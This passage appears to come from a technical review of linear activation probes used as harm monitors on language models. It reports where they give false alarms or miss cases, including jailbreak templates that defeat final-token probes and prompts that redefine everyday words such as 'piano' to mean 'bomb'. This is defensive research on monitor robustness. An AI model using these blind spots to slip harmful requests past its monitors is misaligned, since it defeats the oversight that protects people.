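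One weakness of the experiment is that it has no rephrased versions of the harmful requests. If the probes missed those too, the recovery in the last column would be less impressive, because the new phrasing would make harmful requests look harmless as well. Some of the cleaned texts are also strange. GPT-4o had instructions to choose replacements that sound or look like the originals, with "lauder clothes" for "launder money" as an example. A probe trained only on sensible requests may classify such nonsense either way. Finally, language models wrote both the rephrased texts and much of Alpaca, so the rephrasing may have brought the texts closer in style to the harmless training examples. These weaknesses don't change the basic finding that the probes flag many innocent requests phrased like harmful ones.

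When the team asked three models directly whether each original prompt was safe, the models classified at least 96.5% of every collection correctly. Gemma-3-4B classified 99.2% of AdvBench as harmful, while a probe trained on the same model's activations for a different harmful collection flagged 34.2%. Wang and colleagues conclude that the models understand harmfulness and the probes fail to use that understanding. That is plausible, but asking the question also changes what the model computes. The model may work out whether a request is harmful only when the prompt requires it, in which case a probe applied to the request alone would have less information to use.

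#### Requests, statements and odd spelling

A small forum experiment varied phrasing and content separately. Each of its 20 sets contained a request and a statement about something harmful, such as a bomb, and a matching request and statement about something harmless, such as a candle. The experimenter scored the sentences along a "refusal direction" in nine models. Of the variation that the other factors left unexplained, phrasing (request or statement) accounted for about 64% on average, and content for about 8%.

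This agrees with the results of Wang and colleagues, but it is weak evidence about danger probes. The direction came from phrases of refusal and agreement, such as "I can't" and "Of course", rather than from harmful and harmless prompts. It was the first principal component of the differences between those phrases. Principal component analysis normally subtracts the average difference before finding a direction, and a difference-of-means probe uses that average. The sentences also don't fully separate phrasing from intent, since asking for a bomb-making tutorial is more harmful than stating that bombs are explosive devices.

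Schwarz tested a more superficial change, putting a space between all the characters, and checked that the model still understood the text. Schwarz showed Qwen2.5-32B 151 pairs of requests, each with one harmful and one harmless, and asked which would do more harm if carried out. The model chose correctly 97.7% of the time in normal spelling and 98.3% of the time when the text was spaced out. But of the 135 harmful requests that the probe had flagged in normal spelling and that the model judged correctly in both forms, 50 fell below the probe's threshold when spaced out. Adding an underscore after every letter had a similar effect. As a control, Schwarz spaced out only a few function words, which changed the probe's verdict on 1 of 138 requests.

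Part of this loss occurred because the probe read only the first 64 tokens, which cut off the spaced-out requests. Even so, the probe's output changed while the model's assessment of the request stayed the same.

### Same topic, different request

Wang and colleagues kept the phrasing and changed the content. In the main experiment of *The Entanglement Wall*, Schwarz tried to keep both the topic and the phrasing and change only whether the request was harmful. In each of the 450 pairs, one request is for something that would materially help someone do harm, and the other is for legitimate work on the same topic, such as research, moderation or prevention. As an invented example, the first request might be for an email that tricks employees into giving away their passwords, and the second for a list of the warning signs in such an email.

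Schwarz labelled all the requests by hand. A language model that judged the requests without seeing his labels agreed with 94% of the labels, and leaving out the pairs with labels it contradicted changed no AUROC by more than about 0.02. The model also assessed how well the requests were matched. It found the same topic in 93% of its assessments but the same form of request in only 72%, so some of the remaining differences in score may come from phrasing.

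The difference-of-means probes were trained on AdvBench and Alpaca, using five models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. Their AUROCs were 0.996 to 0.999 on the kind of comparison they were trained on, but only 0.701 to 0.860 on the 70 pairs that Schwarz treats as primary. With the threshold from the training data, they flagged 94 to 100% of the harmful requests in these pairs, but also 69 to 99% of the harmless ones. On another set of 217 pairs, the probe on Llama-3.1-8B flagged every harmful request and all but one of the harmless ones.

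#### Why the ranking survives and the threshold fails

Within a pair, the probes still scored the harmful request higher 83 to 93% of the time. As in the invented four-cell example, a probe can rank requests well and still have a useless threshold, here because the topic can affect the score more than whether the request is harmful. For example, if the harmful and harmless requests score 9 and 7 in a malware pair but 5 and 3 in a fraud pair (invented numbers), any threshold that catches the harmful fraud request also flags the harmless malware request.

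More formally, let t be the part of the score that both requests in a pair share, because of their topic and phrasing. Let δ be the average increase when the request is harmful, and let each score also contain some random variation of its own. If t has standard deviation σ_t, the random part has standard deviation σ_e, and both follow a normal distribution, then

share of pairs ranked correctly = Φ(δ / √(2σ_e²))

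AUROC = Φ(δ / √(2σ_t² + 2σ_e²))

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. The shared part cancels within a pair, so σ_t appears only in the second formula. With δ = 1.4, σ_e = 1 and σ_t = 1.5, the probe ranks 84% of pairs correctly but has an AUROC of only 0.71. These are close to the lower ends of the ranges that Schwarz found.

A shuffling test supports this explanation. Schwarz gave each harmful request a new harmless partner from the same category and compared the scores again.

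| Model | Ranked correctly with own partner | Ranked correctly with another partner |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 82.9% | 71.2% |
| Mistral-7B | 88.6% | 75.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.9% | 85.5% |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 92.9% | 82.5% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 92.9% | 88.0% |

The true partners gave better results on every model, though the difference on the largest one could be due to chance. So even within a category, requests have different starting scores for reasons unrelated to harm. A deployed monitor scores one request at a time, with no partner for comparison, so it can't remove the part of the score that partners share.

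#### Other classifiers make the opposite error

The many false alarms result partly from how Schwarz fitted the probe. Three other classifiers, trained on the same data and activations, made the opposite error on the same 70 pairs and missed real cases. All of them used a threshold from the training data. The table shows the range across the five models and adds two classifiers that saw only the text.

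| Classifier | Pairs ranked correctly | Harmful requests caught | Harmless partners flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 83–93% | 94–100% | 69–99% |
| Logistic regression | 94–97% | 43–67% | 1–7% |
| Support vector machine with a curved boundary | 90–97% | 20–57% | 1–21% |
| Small neural network | 91–97% | 29–53% | 0–6% |
| Word counts | 59% | 73% | 66% |
| Counts of short character sequences | 70% | 79% | 80% |

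The three alternatives had caught 92 to 97% of held-out AdvBench requests at these thresholds. They ranked the pairs even better than difference of means did, but missed at least a third of the harmful requests. Choosing a better threshold only partly fixes this. When Schwarz used labelled pairs to set the threshold for logistic regression, the average of the miss rate and the false-alarm rate was still 16 to 30%, compared with 50% for guessing.

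The last two rows also counter part of the criticism from Wang and colleagues. Classifiers given only words or characters do well on the training task, with AUROCs of 0.976 and 0.987, but they rank the matched pairs much less reliably than any of the probes do. The probes must therefore detect something in the requests beyond the vocabulary of AdvBench. Schwarz concludes that the probes are useful for detecting broad risk but not for determining whether a particular request on a risky topic is legitimate.

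### Training on matched pairs

One fix is to train the probe on matched pairs, so that topic no longer predicts the label. Schwarz tried this on the three smaller models with the 70 primary pairs, testing only on pairs the classifier had not seen, and AUROC rose to between 0.980 and 0.995. Without further training, the same classifiers scored 0.97 to 0.98 on 120 other pairs and 0.93 to 0.97 on the set of 217. The activations therefore contain the information that separates the pairs, but a probe could fit the original training data largely by topic.

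The signal is also present in the text, since text-only classifiers given the same labels did about as well. Adding activations to a score computed from the text alone changed AUROC by −0.002 to −0.005, which is within the margin of error. The repaired probe might therefore be using the model's understanding of the request, or it might be using wording that tends to appear in one half of the pairs, such as "warning signs" or "for our training". A probe that relies on such wording could still be useful while those cues hold, but it would probably fail on a redefined word, where the cue is a rule stated elsewhere in the text.

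An earlier version of the study gives more reason for caution. In it, Schwarz used 163 other pairs, and probes trained on them had AUROCs between 0.89 and 0.93. These fell to between 0.66 and 0.78 when the test pairs came from a batch the probes had not trained on. Word-based classifiers fell from about 0.85 to below 0.60, so both kinds of classifier had partly learned patterns specific to a batch. The probes also flagged between 80 and 100% of XSTest's safe prompts. Training on difficult pairs had made them sensitive to small differences between risky requests, but they no longer classified simpler prompts as harmless.

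The current pairs gave much better transfer, so pair quality seems to matter a great deal. Qwen2.5-32B drafted the 70 primary pairs, and Schwarz reviewed every candidate by hand, which is slow.

#### Better results without matched training

Matched pairs may not be the only way to improve a probe. In a supplementary test, Schwarz fitted probes to a larger reference collection of 1,675 harmful and 1,333 harmless requests. One of them used a whitened difference of means:

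w = Σ⁻¹(μ_harmful − μ_harmless)

where Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how much the activations ordinarily vary in each direction and how these variations go together. Multiplying by its inverse gives less weight to directions with a lot of ordinary variation. If topic causes much of that variation, whitening reduces its influence on the score.

At a threshold chosen on other reference data, this probe caught 94 to 97% of the harmful requests in the 70 primary pairs and flagged 16 to 26% of their partners. On the set of 217 pairs, it caught 81 to 85% and flagged 5 to 7%. The probe did far better than the original one, although it was never trained on matched pairs. Schwarz chose the method after seeing how well it ranked these pairs, and points out that the figures may therefore be optimistic. Even so, the "wall" in the title is a better description of the methods Schwarz tested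 first than of activations in general.

### Two very different results on XSTest

Wang and colleagues' probes flagged 40 to 80% of XSTest's safe prompts, which use alarming words harmlessly, while Schwarz's original probes flagged 0 to 1.2% of them. The two studies used similar kinds of models, so the difference probably comes from how they built their probes. Schwarz also tested a separate sensor that reads the model's reply, which provides a third set-up for comparison.

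| | Wang and colleagues | Schwarz's probe | Schwarz's sensor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training or reference data | Standard harmful and harmless collections | AdvBench and Alpaca | 43 categories of request, 24 dangerous and 19 harmless |
| What it reads | Last token of the prompt | First 64 tokens of the prompt | Opening of the reply |
| How it combines tokens | One token only | Highest value of each number | Average |
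| Threshold | The classifier's own boundary | Catches about 95% of other harmful requests | Zero |
| Safe XSTest prompts flagged | 40–80% | 0–1.2% | 63–70% |

For each token of the reply, the sensor looks for the most similar reference activation in the dangerous categories and in the harmless ones, using cosine similarity:

margin = (highest similarity to a dangerous reference) − (highest similarity to a harmless reference)

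The sensor blocks the reply if the average margin over the reply's opening is above zero. A correct answer about killing a process could well be closer to a reference for some kind of attack than to one for an everyday task. The sensor runs on the same three smaller models as the probe, but its false-alarm rate is more than 50 times as high, so the rate can't be a fixed property of a model's activations.

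The type of classifier is unlikely to explain the difference between the two studies. Wang and colleagues used a support vector machine, but when Schwarz trained one on AdvBench and Alpaca, it flagged none of the 250 safe prompts. The remaining candidates are the training data, the choice of tokens and the threshold, which neither study varied one at a time. Wang and colleagues read only the last token in the last layer, which may depend more on how the prompt is phrased and how it ends. Schwarz's pooling takes the highest value of each number across tokens. Adding tokens can raise these values but never lower them, so a prompt's length can affect its score. The primary matched requests are 20 to 38 words long and many XSTest prompts are much shorter, which might be one reason the same probe flags most of the matched requests and almost none of the XSTest prompts.

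A low false-alarm rate on XSTest is not good evidence that a probe understands the alarming words. The text-only classifier that counts character sequences flagged only 0.8% of the safe prompts, and the one that counts words flagged 4.8%, though neither can represent which sense of "kill" a sentence uses. They probably do well because AdvBench requests tend to be long commands to write or explain something, while XSTest prompts tend to be short questions. The AUROCs of 0.996 to 0.999 for Schwarz's probes also come from comparing AdvBench requests with these safe XSTest prompts, so differences in style may raise those scores too.

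The test by Tsatsos described earlier is fairer, because it used both the safe and the unsafe prompts and held out the alarming words in turn. The probes clearly beat a text-only baseline, which is the best evidence from XSTest that a probe can pick up more than the alarming word. But only some of the safe prompts give the word a different sense. Others use its ordinary sense and are safe for another reason, such as asking about a historical event, so an overall score doesn't show how well a probe handles changes of sense alone.

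### Changing the rule and keeping the scenario

No published study appears to test a danger probe on words that the prompt has redefined. The closest experiment is in *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?*, where Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues (2026) studied probes that check text against written regulations. They kept a scenario the same and changed the rule that applied to it, so that identical words described a violation under one rule and acceptable conduct under the other. The rule plays the same role as a declared redefinition.

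Their probe, a difference of means fitted to labelled cases, had an average AUROC of 0.952 on a standard collection covering 20 areas of regulation when the text included the correct rule. The average was 0.955 when the team refitted the probe either without any rule or with a rule from an unrelated area. The probe evidently didn't need the rule, and neither did a simple word-based classifier, which reached 0.931 from the scenarios alone. A company that kept data far too long probably sounds guilty whatever the exact limit is, so we can't use this collection to test whether a probe is able to use a rule.

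The team therefore built a set in which neither the rule nor the scenario gives away the answer. An invented example shows the design:

| | Company deletes data after 60 days | Company deletes data after 400 days |
|---|---|---|
| Rule: delete within 90 days | Compliant | Violation |
| Rule: keep for at least 180 days | Violation | Compliant |

The set has 200 groups of four texts. Within each group, each rule and each scenario appears once with each label. Classifiers that counted words in the rule, the scenario or both scored an AUROC of exactly 0.500.

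| Method | AUROC on the crossed set |
|---|---|
| Word counts | 0.500 |
| Fixed probes on three models | 0.50–0.54 |
| Best probe retrained on the crossed set | 0.670 |
| Separate monitoring model that receives the rule | 0.535 |
| Language model answering in one token | 0.507 |
| Same language model reasoning step by step | 0.849 |

The fixed probes were little better than guessing. Retraining on the crossed set, which contains all four combinations of word and meaning, helped only somewhat. The best retrained probe classified all four cases correctly in 11% of the groups, compared with 6.25% for guessing ((1/2)⁴). Reasoning step by step raised this to about 74%, although Sadhu and colleagues ran that test on only 40 groups with one prompt.

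The row for one-token answers shows that the language model did no better than chance when it had to answer immediately. It apparently hadn't worked out whether the rule was broken, so a probe reading activations at that point would have had little to find. These results show that some changes of context require reasoning, and that a probe can't detect the result of that reasoning if it reads the activations too early. They don't show that probes fail on redefined words once the model has adopted the new meaning. Sadhu and colleagues didn't test a probe on activations from after the reasoning.

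Handling a redefined word may be easier for a model than comparing 400 days with a limit. In the letter-and-mouse experiment, Qwen2.5-14B gave the redefined word a much higher probability without any intermediate reasoning. A probe for redefined words could therefore do better than these compliance probes, at least when the new meaning needs no calculation.

Latent Policy Guard, the separate monitoring model in the table, failed in a way that resembles some of the behavioural results on redefinition. In another test, Sadhu and colleagues replaced the rule that a case violated with its permissive counterpart. The monitor identified the relevant rule's position in the list with 91 to 95% accuracy, but changed its verdict in only 7.1% of cases. Stringli and colleagues similarly saw models repeat a redefined constant correctly and then calculate with the old value. A test of whether a model has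 adopted a new definition therefore has to measure whether the model uses it, not just whether it can find it.

### Ambiguous words and sparse features

Researchers have tested sparse autoencoders on changes in a word's meaning more directly than they have tested danger probes. If each feature in an autoencoder's dictionary stands for one concept, "space" should activate one feature in a sentence about astronauts and another in a sentence about the gap between someone's teeth.

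Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words*, checked this with 1,112 pairs of sentences. Both sentences in a pair contain the same word, with different senses in half of the pairs and the same sense in the other half. For each pair, they looked at whether the most active feature at the word was the same in both sentences. Two of their measures are

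specificity = share of different-sense pairs with different top features

recall = share of same-sense pairs with the same top feature

A good dictionary needs both high specificity and high recall. If every sentence had its own top feature, specificity would be perfect but recall would be zero, and the features would track the sentence rather than the word's sense. The same-sense pairs are the control missing from the earlier comparison of two uses of "bank".

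Larger dictionaries generally separated the senses better, up to a certain size. TopK and JumpReLU, two newer ways of deciding which features become active, were designed to reconstruct activations more accurately with fewer features. Both did worse than the older ReLU on a score that combines recall with precision (how often a shared top feature means a shared sense). Minegishi and colleagues also found that features in deeper layers and features of the attention output distinguished senses better.

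These results don't transfer directly to monitors. The experiments mainly used GPT-2 small, a model from 2019, and ordinary dictionary senses. Looking only at the most active feature could also miss a change of sense that shows up in the second or third. But the method would suit a feature labelled "explosives". One could compare a bomb in a car with a film that was a bomb at the box office, and then with another real bomb in a differently worded sentence. For a meaning invented in the prompt, the same comparison would need a larger model and a check that the model was using the new meaning.

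## Which layer and which token to read

In the sparse-autoencoder tests, deeper layers and attention outputs separated a word's senses better than other parts of the model did. Anyone who builds a probe also has to choose a layer, component and token. The choice matters more for redefined words than for ordinary ones, because the new meaning comes from elsewhere in the text and has to reach the token the probe reads.

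### Before and after the definition

A short message might declare a new meaning for a word: "In this chat, 'piano' means 'bomb'. The piano arrives on Friday." The lookup table gives both occurrences of "piano" the same numbers because it depends only on the word. The first "piano" comes before "bomb", so no layer can add the new meaning to it. At "bomb", attention can draw on the earlier words "piano" and "means", so the activation there can record that "piano" stands for "bomb". At the second "piano", attention can then retrieve that record and add information about bombs to the activation.

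When a prompt redefines "piano" to mean "bomb", the model needs at least two layers to apply that meaning to a later "piano". One layer marks "bomb" as the meaning of "piano", and a later one fetches it. In the first layer, the second "piano" can pick up "bomb" only as one of several earlier words, much as it would from an unrelated sentence about a bomb. A probe on an early layer therefore reads mostly the word itself. A deeper layer can hold the new meaning, but the model may instead leave the information at "bomb" until a question requires it.

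The definition can also come after the word is used, as in "The piano arrives on Friday. In this chat, 'piano' means 'bomb'." Each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens, so every activation in the first sentence is the same as if the message had ended there. The "piano" inside the definition also comes before "bomb", so its activations aren't affected by that word either.

| Can this token's activation link "piano" to a bomb? | Definition first | Definition last |
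|---|---|---|
| "piano" in the definition | No | No |
| "piano" in the sentence about Friday | Yes, in deeper layers | No |
| "Friday" | Yes, in deeper layers | No |
| Last token of the whole prompt | Yes, in deeper layers | Yes, in deeper layers |

When the definition comes last, a probe that reads only the word "piano" must miss the new meaning, however well the model interprets the whole message. The same problem can cause false alarms. If a text mentions "Anthrax" and explains only afterwards that this is a band, a monitor that scores each token as it arrives scores the name without that explanation.

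Pooling token scores can hide the problem. The definition contains "bomb", so a monitor that uses the highest token score may flag the message whether the definition comes first or last, even if the probe hasn't linked "piano" to "bomb". A fair control would be "In this chat, 'violin' means 'bomb'. The piano arrives on Friday." If "piano" scores as high here as the second "piano" does in the original message, the probe is responding to a nearby "bomb" rather than to the redefinition.

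### The word's own token and the end of the text

The word's own token may not reflect a new definition, even when the definition comes first. In David and Fomin's weekday test on Gemma-31B, the scrambled calendar came before the day's token, but the activations at that token still followed the old order. The new order appeared only towards the end of the sentence.

The experiments that swapped one day for another show roughly at what depth the model uses the day. In about the first fifth of the layers, inserting the new day one token away from the right place still changed the answer, so the model had not yet tied the day to its position. By about 45% of the depth, the swap worked only at the day's own token. By about 70%, the answer was already determined. A probe that reads the day's token in a late layer may therefore be reading an activation that the model no longer uses. These depths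 are approximate because the experiments included the misplaced-swap control at only two of the layers where swaps worked.

Harmful requests can show the opposite pattern, with the signal at the request's words instead of at the end of the prompt. *Before the Last Token* (Doda, 2026) tested final-token probes on harmful requests inside jailbreak templates designed to get past a model's safety training. The probes missed many of these prompts, but the same probes gave high scores at the request's own tokens in every missed prompt where Doda could locate the original request. Taking the highest score over the whole prompt caught every jailbreak but also flagged every harmless XSTest prompt.

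The two results are compatible. A model uses the final token's activation to predict what comes next, so that activation contains the information needed for the prediction. Answering a question about the day after Wednesday requires the new calendar, so the final activation reflects it. A jailbreak template can surround a request with so much other material that the final activation no longer resembles that of a plain harmful request. The final activation is therefore not a reliable summary of all the preceding text.

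A common compromise is to read the last token of the user's instruction, before the markers that open the model's reply. Zhao and colleagues (2025), whose work Schwarz summarises, found a direction for harmfulness there and a separate direction for refusal at the tokens that follow. However, in 71 of 75 training runs examined in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026), the score along a harm direction depended largely on which token ended the instruction. The texts in a rebinding test should therefore all end with the same token, or a change in punctuation could look like a change in meaning.

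*Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026) compares read positions on three models using F1, which combines the share of harmful prompts caught with the share of flags that are correct. On Llama-8B, F1 was 86.3 for the last token, 84.1 for the average over all tokens and 80.6 for the first token. The order was the same on the other two models. The activation at a prompt's first token can't contain information about later tokens, so its high score must come from how harmful and harmless prompts tend to begin, or from the mix of the two in the test set, since flagging everything gives a high F1 when most prompts are harmful. A dataset where the first token does nearly as well as the last is a weak test of whether a probe handles context.

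The distance between the harmful text and the token the probe reads also matters, but less than one might expect. Adding 200 harmless tokens to the end of jailbreak prompts lowered the last-token F1 on Llama-8B by 4.8 points. A test of rebinding should also vary how much text separates the definition, the word and the token the probe reads.

Causal evidence also supports reading late in the prompt. *Why Do Large Language Models Generate Harmful Content?* (2026) replaced activations in each quarter of a prompt with activations from harmless text. Replacing those in the final quarter had the strongest effect on whether the model produced harmful output. But a linear probe may not read the concept best at the tokens that most affect the output.

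### Early, middle and late layers

At the last token, the choice among late layers made little difference to the weekday result in Gemma-31B. David and Fomin measured every layer and found that the similarity score for the imposed order was near zero or noisy in the early and middle layers, then rose to a broad plateau, while the natural order disappeared. At the layer they used throughout, three quarters of the way through the model, the score was 0.86, close to its peak of 0.88. In Qwen-27B, the peak was 0.11 higher than the score at that depth.

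The reversals that Lampinen and colleagues found also persisted across layers. In Gemma 3 27B, a probe could read factuality reliably from around layers 24 to 26, a little over a third of the way through the model. By then its scores for the answers about consciousness and chakras had already reversed, and they mostly stayed reversed in later layers. Moving the probe to another layer would not have solved the problem, because every layer that gave reliable scores for general facts also gave reversed scores for answers on the conversation's topic.

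In both studies, the late layers follow the context. That is an error if the probe is supposed to track a fixed fact, but a monitor has to follow the context when a word has a new meaning. Whether a layer is a good choice can therefore depend on the concept.

Wang and colleagues compared probes for harmful requests at the first, middle and last layers, always reading the last token. The new data in this table are all harmful requests from AdvBench, so accuracy on them is the share that the probe flagged.

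| Accuracy | First layer | Middle layer | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B, familiar data | 94.2% | 99.7% | 99.6% |
| Gemma-3-4B, new data | 24.0% | 38.4% | 34.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, familiar data | 97.9% | 99.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, new data | 23.3% | 31.7% | 41.7% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, familiar data | 97.1% | 99.9% | 99.6% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, new data | 32.5% | 46.0% | 43.4% |

Probes at all three layers missed more than half of the new requests. Those at the middle and last layers did better than those at the first, but not nearly enough to make up for the training data. On familiar data, first-layer probes still separated the two collections with 94 to 98% accuracy. The last token has had at most one round of attention by that layer, so a probe doesn't need much context to do well on data like this.

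### Attention and MLP outputs

Most of these studies probe the residual stream. He et al. also trained probes on the separate outputs of attention and of the MLP, and these usually scored higher on log-space AUROC, a version of AUROC that gives more weight to low false-positive rates. For chemical weapons, probes on MLP outputs scored higher than residual-stream probes by 12 points on Llama-3.1-8B, 6.6 on Qwen3-8B and 10.9 on Gemma-2-9B.

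The gains were smaller for biological weapons, and the best component varied by model. Attention outputs beat the residual stream by 1.5 points on Llama and 2.4 on Gemma. On Qwen, MLP outputs were 3.6 points better than the residual stream and 0.6 better than attention outputs.

It is unclear why the two outputs work better than the residual stream, which adds them up. He and colleagues' probe reads all layers at once, so on the residual stream it could recover the sum of the two outputs by subtracting each layer from the next, but it could not separate them. Separating them may help if only one carries the signal. The probe may also be easier to fit on the two outputs, because the residual stream repeats at each layer what earlier layers added, including the word's own numbers from the lookup table. He and colleagues did not test these explanations.

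In the chemical-weapons results, MLP outputs beat attention outputs by up to 9.8 points. The MLP processes what attention has brought in, so it may be where the model combines a word with its context. Attention output is also a plausible place to read a redefined word, since it contains what the token has just collected from earlier text. Which component works best for redefined words is an open question.

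### Choosing a layer on familiar data

Researchers usually try every layer and keep the one with the best score on data like the training set. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026), for example, uses the earliest layer with the highest cross-validated AUROC on the training data. This properly keeps the test data out of the choice, but many layers may score almost perfectly on familiar data. Wu and Wei (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, wanted to measure how probes improve with more data and larger models. They found existing safety datasets too small or already saturated, so they built six new ones.

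Schwarz's choice of layers is an example of this problem. For each model, Schwarz chose the layer with the highest AUROC on 100 further AdvBench requests and 100 Alpaca instructions, or the lowest such layer if there was an exact tie.

| Model | Chosen layer (counting from 0) | Number of layers | AUROC, AdvBench against XSTest | AUROC, matched requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 10 | 32 | 0.998 | 0.701 |
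| Mistral-7B | 16 | 32 | 0.996 | 0.751 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 19 | 28 | 0.999 | 0.812 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 18 | 40 | 0.997 | 0.818 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 47 | 64 | 0.999 | 0.860 |

The chosen layers range from a third to three quarters of the way through the five models. The models' scores are almost identical on the broad comparison but differ much more on the matched requests. The model with the shallowest chosen layer has the lowest matched score and the one with the deepest has the highest, as expected if deeper layers hold more context. But the models also differ in size and family, so five aren't enough to show that depth is the cause. Choosing the lowest layer in a tie is a poor convention for redefined words because it favours layers where less context has reached the token, though it is reasonable for many other purposes.

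The simplified picture of word and meaning shows why familiar data can't settle the choice. There, a text's activation is x·u + y·m, with x = ±1 for the word and y = ±1 for the meaning. Suppose that in layer A, ‖u‖² is 3 and ‖m‖² is 1. In layer B, the sizes are the other way round. A difference-of-means probe on each layer gives these scores, apart from a constant scale:

| Text | Layer A | Layer B |
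|---|---|---|
| Dangerous word, dangerous meaning | 4 | 4 |
| Harmless word, harmless meaning | −4 | −4 |
| Dangerous word, harmless meaning | 2 | −2 |
| Harmless word, dangerous meaning | −2 | 2 |

Ordinary selection data contain only the first two rows, where the layers are equally good. With a threshold of zero, layer A gets both of the other rows wrong and layer B gets both right. A rule that breaks ties by taking the earliest layer would choose A if it came before B.

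The layer test by Wang and colleagues found something similar with Llama-3.1-8B. The middle layer beat the last by 0.1 percentage points on familiar data, so someone following the usual rule would choose it, but it was 10 points worse on new data. *Activation Oracles* (2025) reports a related pattern for language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Their accuracy on familiar kinds of classification was similar whether the activations came from 25%, 50% or 75% of the model's depth. On several unfamiliar tasks, such as uncovering a secret that a model had been trained to keep, they did worse with activations from 75% depth than from 50%.

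#### A better selection set

A selection set for redefined words needs the two missing rows, which are everyday words with dangerous meanings and dangerous words with harmless ones, in sentences with the same form. A suitable measure would be the chance that a text of the first kind scores above one of the second. This measure would separate layers A and B completely, because it is 0 for a probe that reads only the word and 1 for one that reads only the meaning.

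The set should also place the definition both before and after the word, and include new meanings that the text shows through use without defining them. It should record whether the model adopts each new meaning. Otherwise, the search might favor a layer for being unaffected by definitions that didn't affect the model either. The words should differ from those in the final test, because trying dozens of layers, three components and several token positions gives hundreds of candidates, and the best one will look better than it is on the data used to select it.

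Lampinen and colleagues chose which layer to read partly by its scores on general questions within long conversations. But scores on those questions mostly held steady during the conversations, so they gave little guidance on which layer would work for questions about the conversation's topic.

Holding out whole datasets is another improvement. In *Latent Undertow* (2026), the best probe on Llama-3.1-8B had an AUROC of 0.998 on familiar data, but averaged 0.918 when each test dataset was left out of training. The lower scores leave more room for differences between layers to show. *Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot* (2026) proposes comparing layers chosen by training AUROC with layers chosen by performance on new jailbreak templates. Neither approach is enough for rebinding if the held-out texts use words in their usual sense.

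Schwarz used matched pairs to choose a read point in Llama-3.1-8B from five layers and four places within each layer. The resulting probe had an AUROC of 0.993 on held-out pairs. But classifiers trained on the same pairs at one fixed layer per model did about as well, so the matched labels seem to have mattered much more than the search for a read point.

### Combining layers

A builder can also combine signals from several layers instead of choosing one. In *ForeSight* (2026), a method that does this on Llama-3.1-8B had a mean F1 of 73.1, compared with 59.9 for the single layer chosen as best and 60.9 for the last layer. The layer chosen as best can score below the last when the choice relies on different data from the test. The method also selects a small set of informative numbers from each activation. On another model, that selection alone raised F1 from 80.0 to 86.7, so the gain on Llama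 may not come only from using more layers.

Learned combinations worked better in two other studies. *A BERTology View of LLM Orchestrations* (2026) found that learning how much weight to give each token and layer worked better than fixed read points for detecting toxic chat. *Cross-Layer Attention Probing for Fine-Grained Hallucination Detection* (2025) found that a probe that weights the layers transferred better to new domains than using the last layer, the layer with the best validation score or a majority vote of all layers, although it was detecting false statements rather than danger.

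Reading more layers also gives a probe more ways to fit the word itself rather than its meaning in context. In Llama-3.1-8B, reading all 32 layers means 131,072 numbers per token instead of 4,096. If dangerous words always have dangerous meanings in the training data, the labels provide no basis for weighting late layers more than early ones. A majority vote across layers could do even worse on a redefined word, because the early layers hold mostly the old meaning and could outvote the late ones.

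Subtracting layers makes more sense in this case. Suppose that an early layer's score contains only the word, s_early = a·x, and a late layer's score contains the word and the meaning, s_late = a·x + b·y. Then

s_late − s_early = b·y

and only the meaning is left. Real layers won't carry the word's part forward unchanged, so the subtraction would be imperfect.

Schwarz tested a version of this on matched requests by putting each layer's scores on a common scale and subtracting an early layer's score from a later one's. Across three models, this difference ranked 93 to 99% of the pairs correctly, with AUROCs between 0.79 and 0.91. The original probes did worse on the same models, but Schwarz also changed the reference data, prompt format and pooling, so the improvement may have other causes. The whitened probe did better with a single layer, with AUROCs of 0.95 to 0.97.

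Those requests differed in what the user wanted, but their words kept their usual meanings. The subtraction makes more sense for a redefined word, because the early layers can't yet represent the new meaning. However, the probe still has to read the right token. In "The piano arrives on Friday. In this chat, 'piano' means 'bomb'", the word "bomb" comes after "piano", so neither the early nor the late activation at "piano" contains anything about the bomb, and subtracting one from the other can't reveal it.

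## Monitors built for deployment

Most of the probes described so far scored finished texts in experiments, where errors harmed nobody. A deployed monitor has to score text while someone waits for a reply, and a false alarm can interrupt legitimate work. Several AI companies have published results from such monitors. None tested redefined words separately, but the results show how often alarming words in harmless text cause errors and what it takes to reduce those errors.

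### From token scores to a refusal

As the model processes a prompt and writes its reply, the probe gives each new token a score. A pooling rule combines these into a running score, and the monitor acts if the running score crosses the threshold. *Undercurrent* (2026), which describes a software library for running probes on live models, distinguishes between inline probes, which can stop a reply, and asynchronous probes, which only observe. An inline probe can delay the reply, and the operator has to decide whether to release or block the text if the probe doesn't respond in time.

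Harmful exchanges are rare, so even a probe with a low false-positive rate raises mostly false alarms. At a 1% rate, one million harmless exchanges produce 10,000 false alarms. If the same traffic includes 100 harmful exchanges and the probe catches 90, it raises 10,090 flags, and fewer than one in a hundred is correct.

Many systems therefore use a cascade. The probe checks everything, and a classifier that needs more compute, usually another language model, checks only what the probe flags. If the classifier clears 99% of the false alarms and confirms 95% of the real cases (invented rates), about 100 false alarms and 86 correct flags remain, and the classifier has read about 1% of the traffic. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues found that linear probes performed about as well as a separate classifier 2% of the size of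 the model they monitored, with almost no extra compute. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) also lists activation probes as the layer before a model-based reviewer in its internal monitoring.

A cascade helps much more with the false positives that redefined words can cause than with the false negatives. The classifier can clear a review of an Anthrax concert that the probe flagged, but it never sees a text that the probe scored low because an everyday word stood for something dangerous.

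### Technical terms in harmless conversations

He and colleagues, several of whom work at Anthropic, traced false alarms on technical terms partly to pooling rules that let a few high-scoring tokens determine the probe's output. One probe with such a rule flagged a novelist's request for names for fictional diseases, apparently because it included a made-up name based on Ebola.

The probe they started from already averages the token scores z over the latest 16 tokens:

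z̄_t = (z_t + z_(t−1) + … + z_(t−15)) / 16

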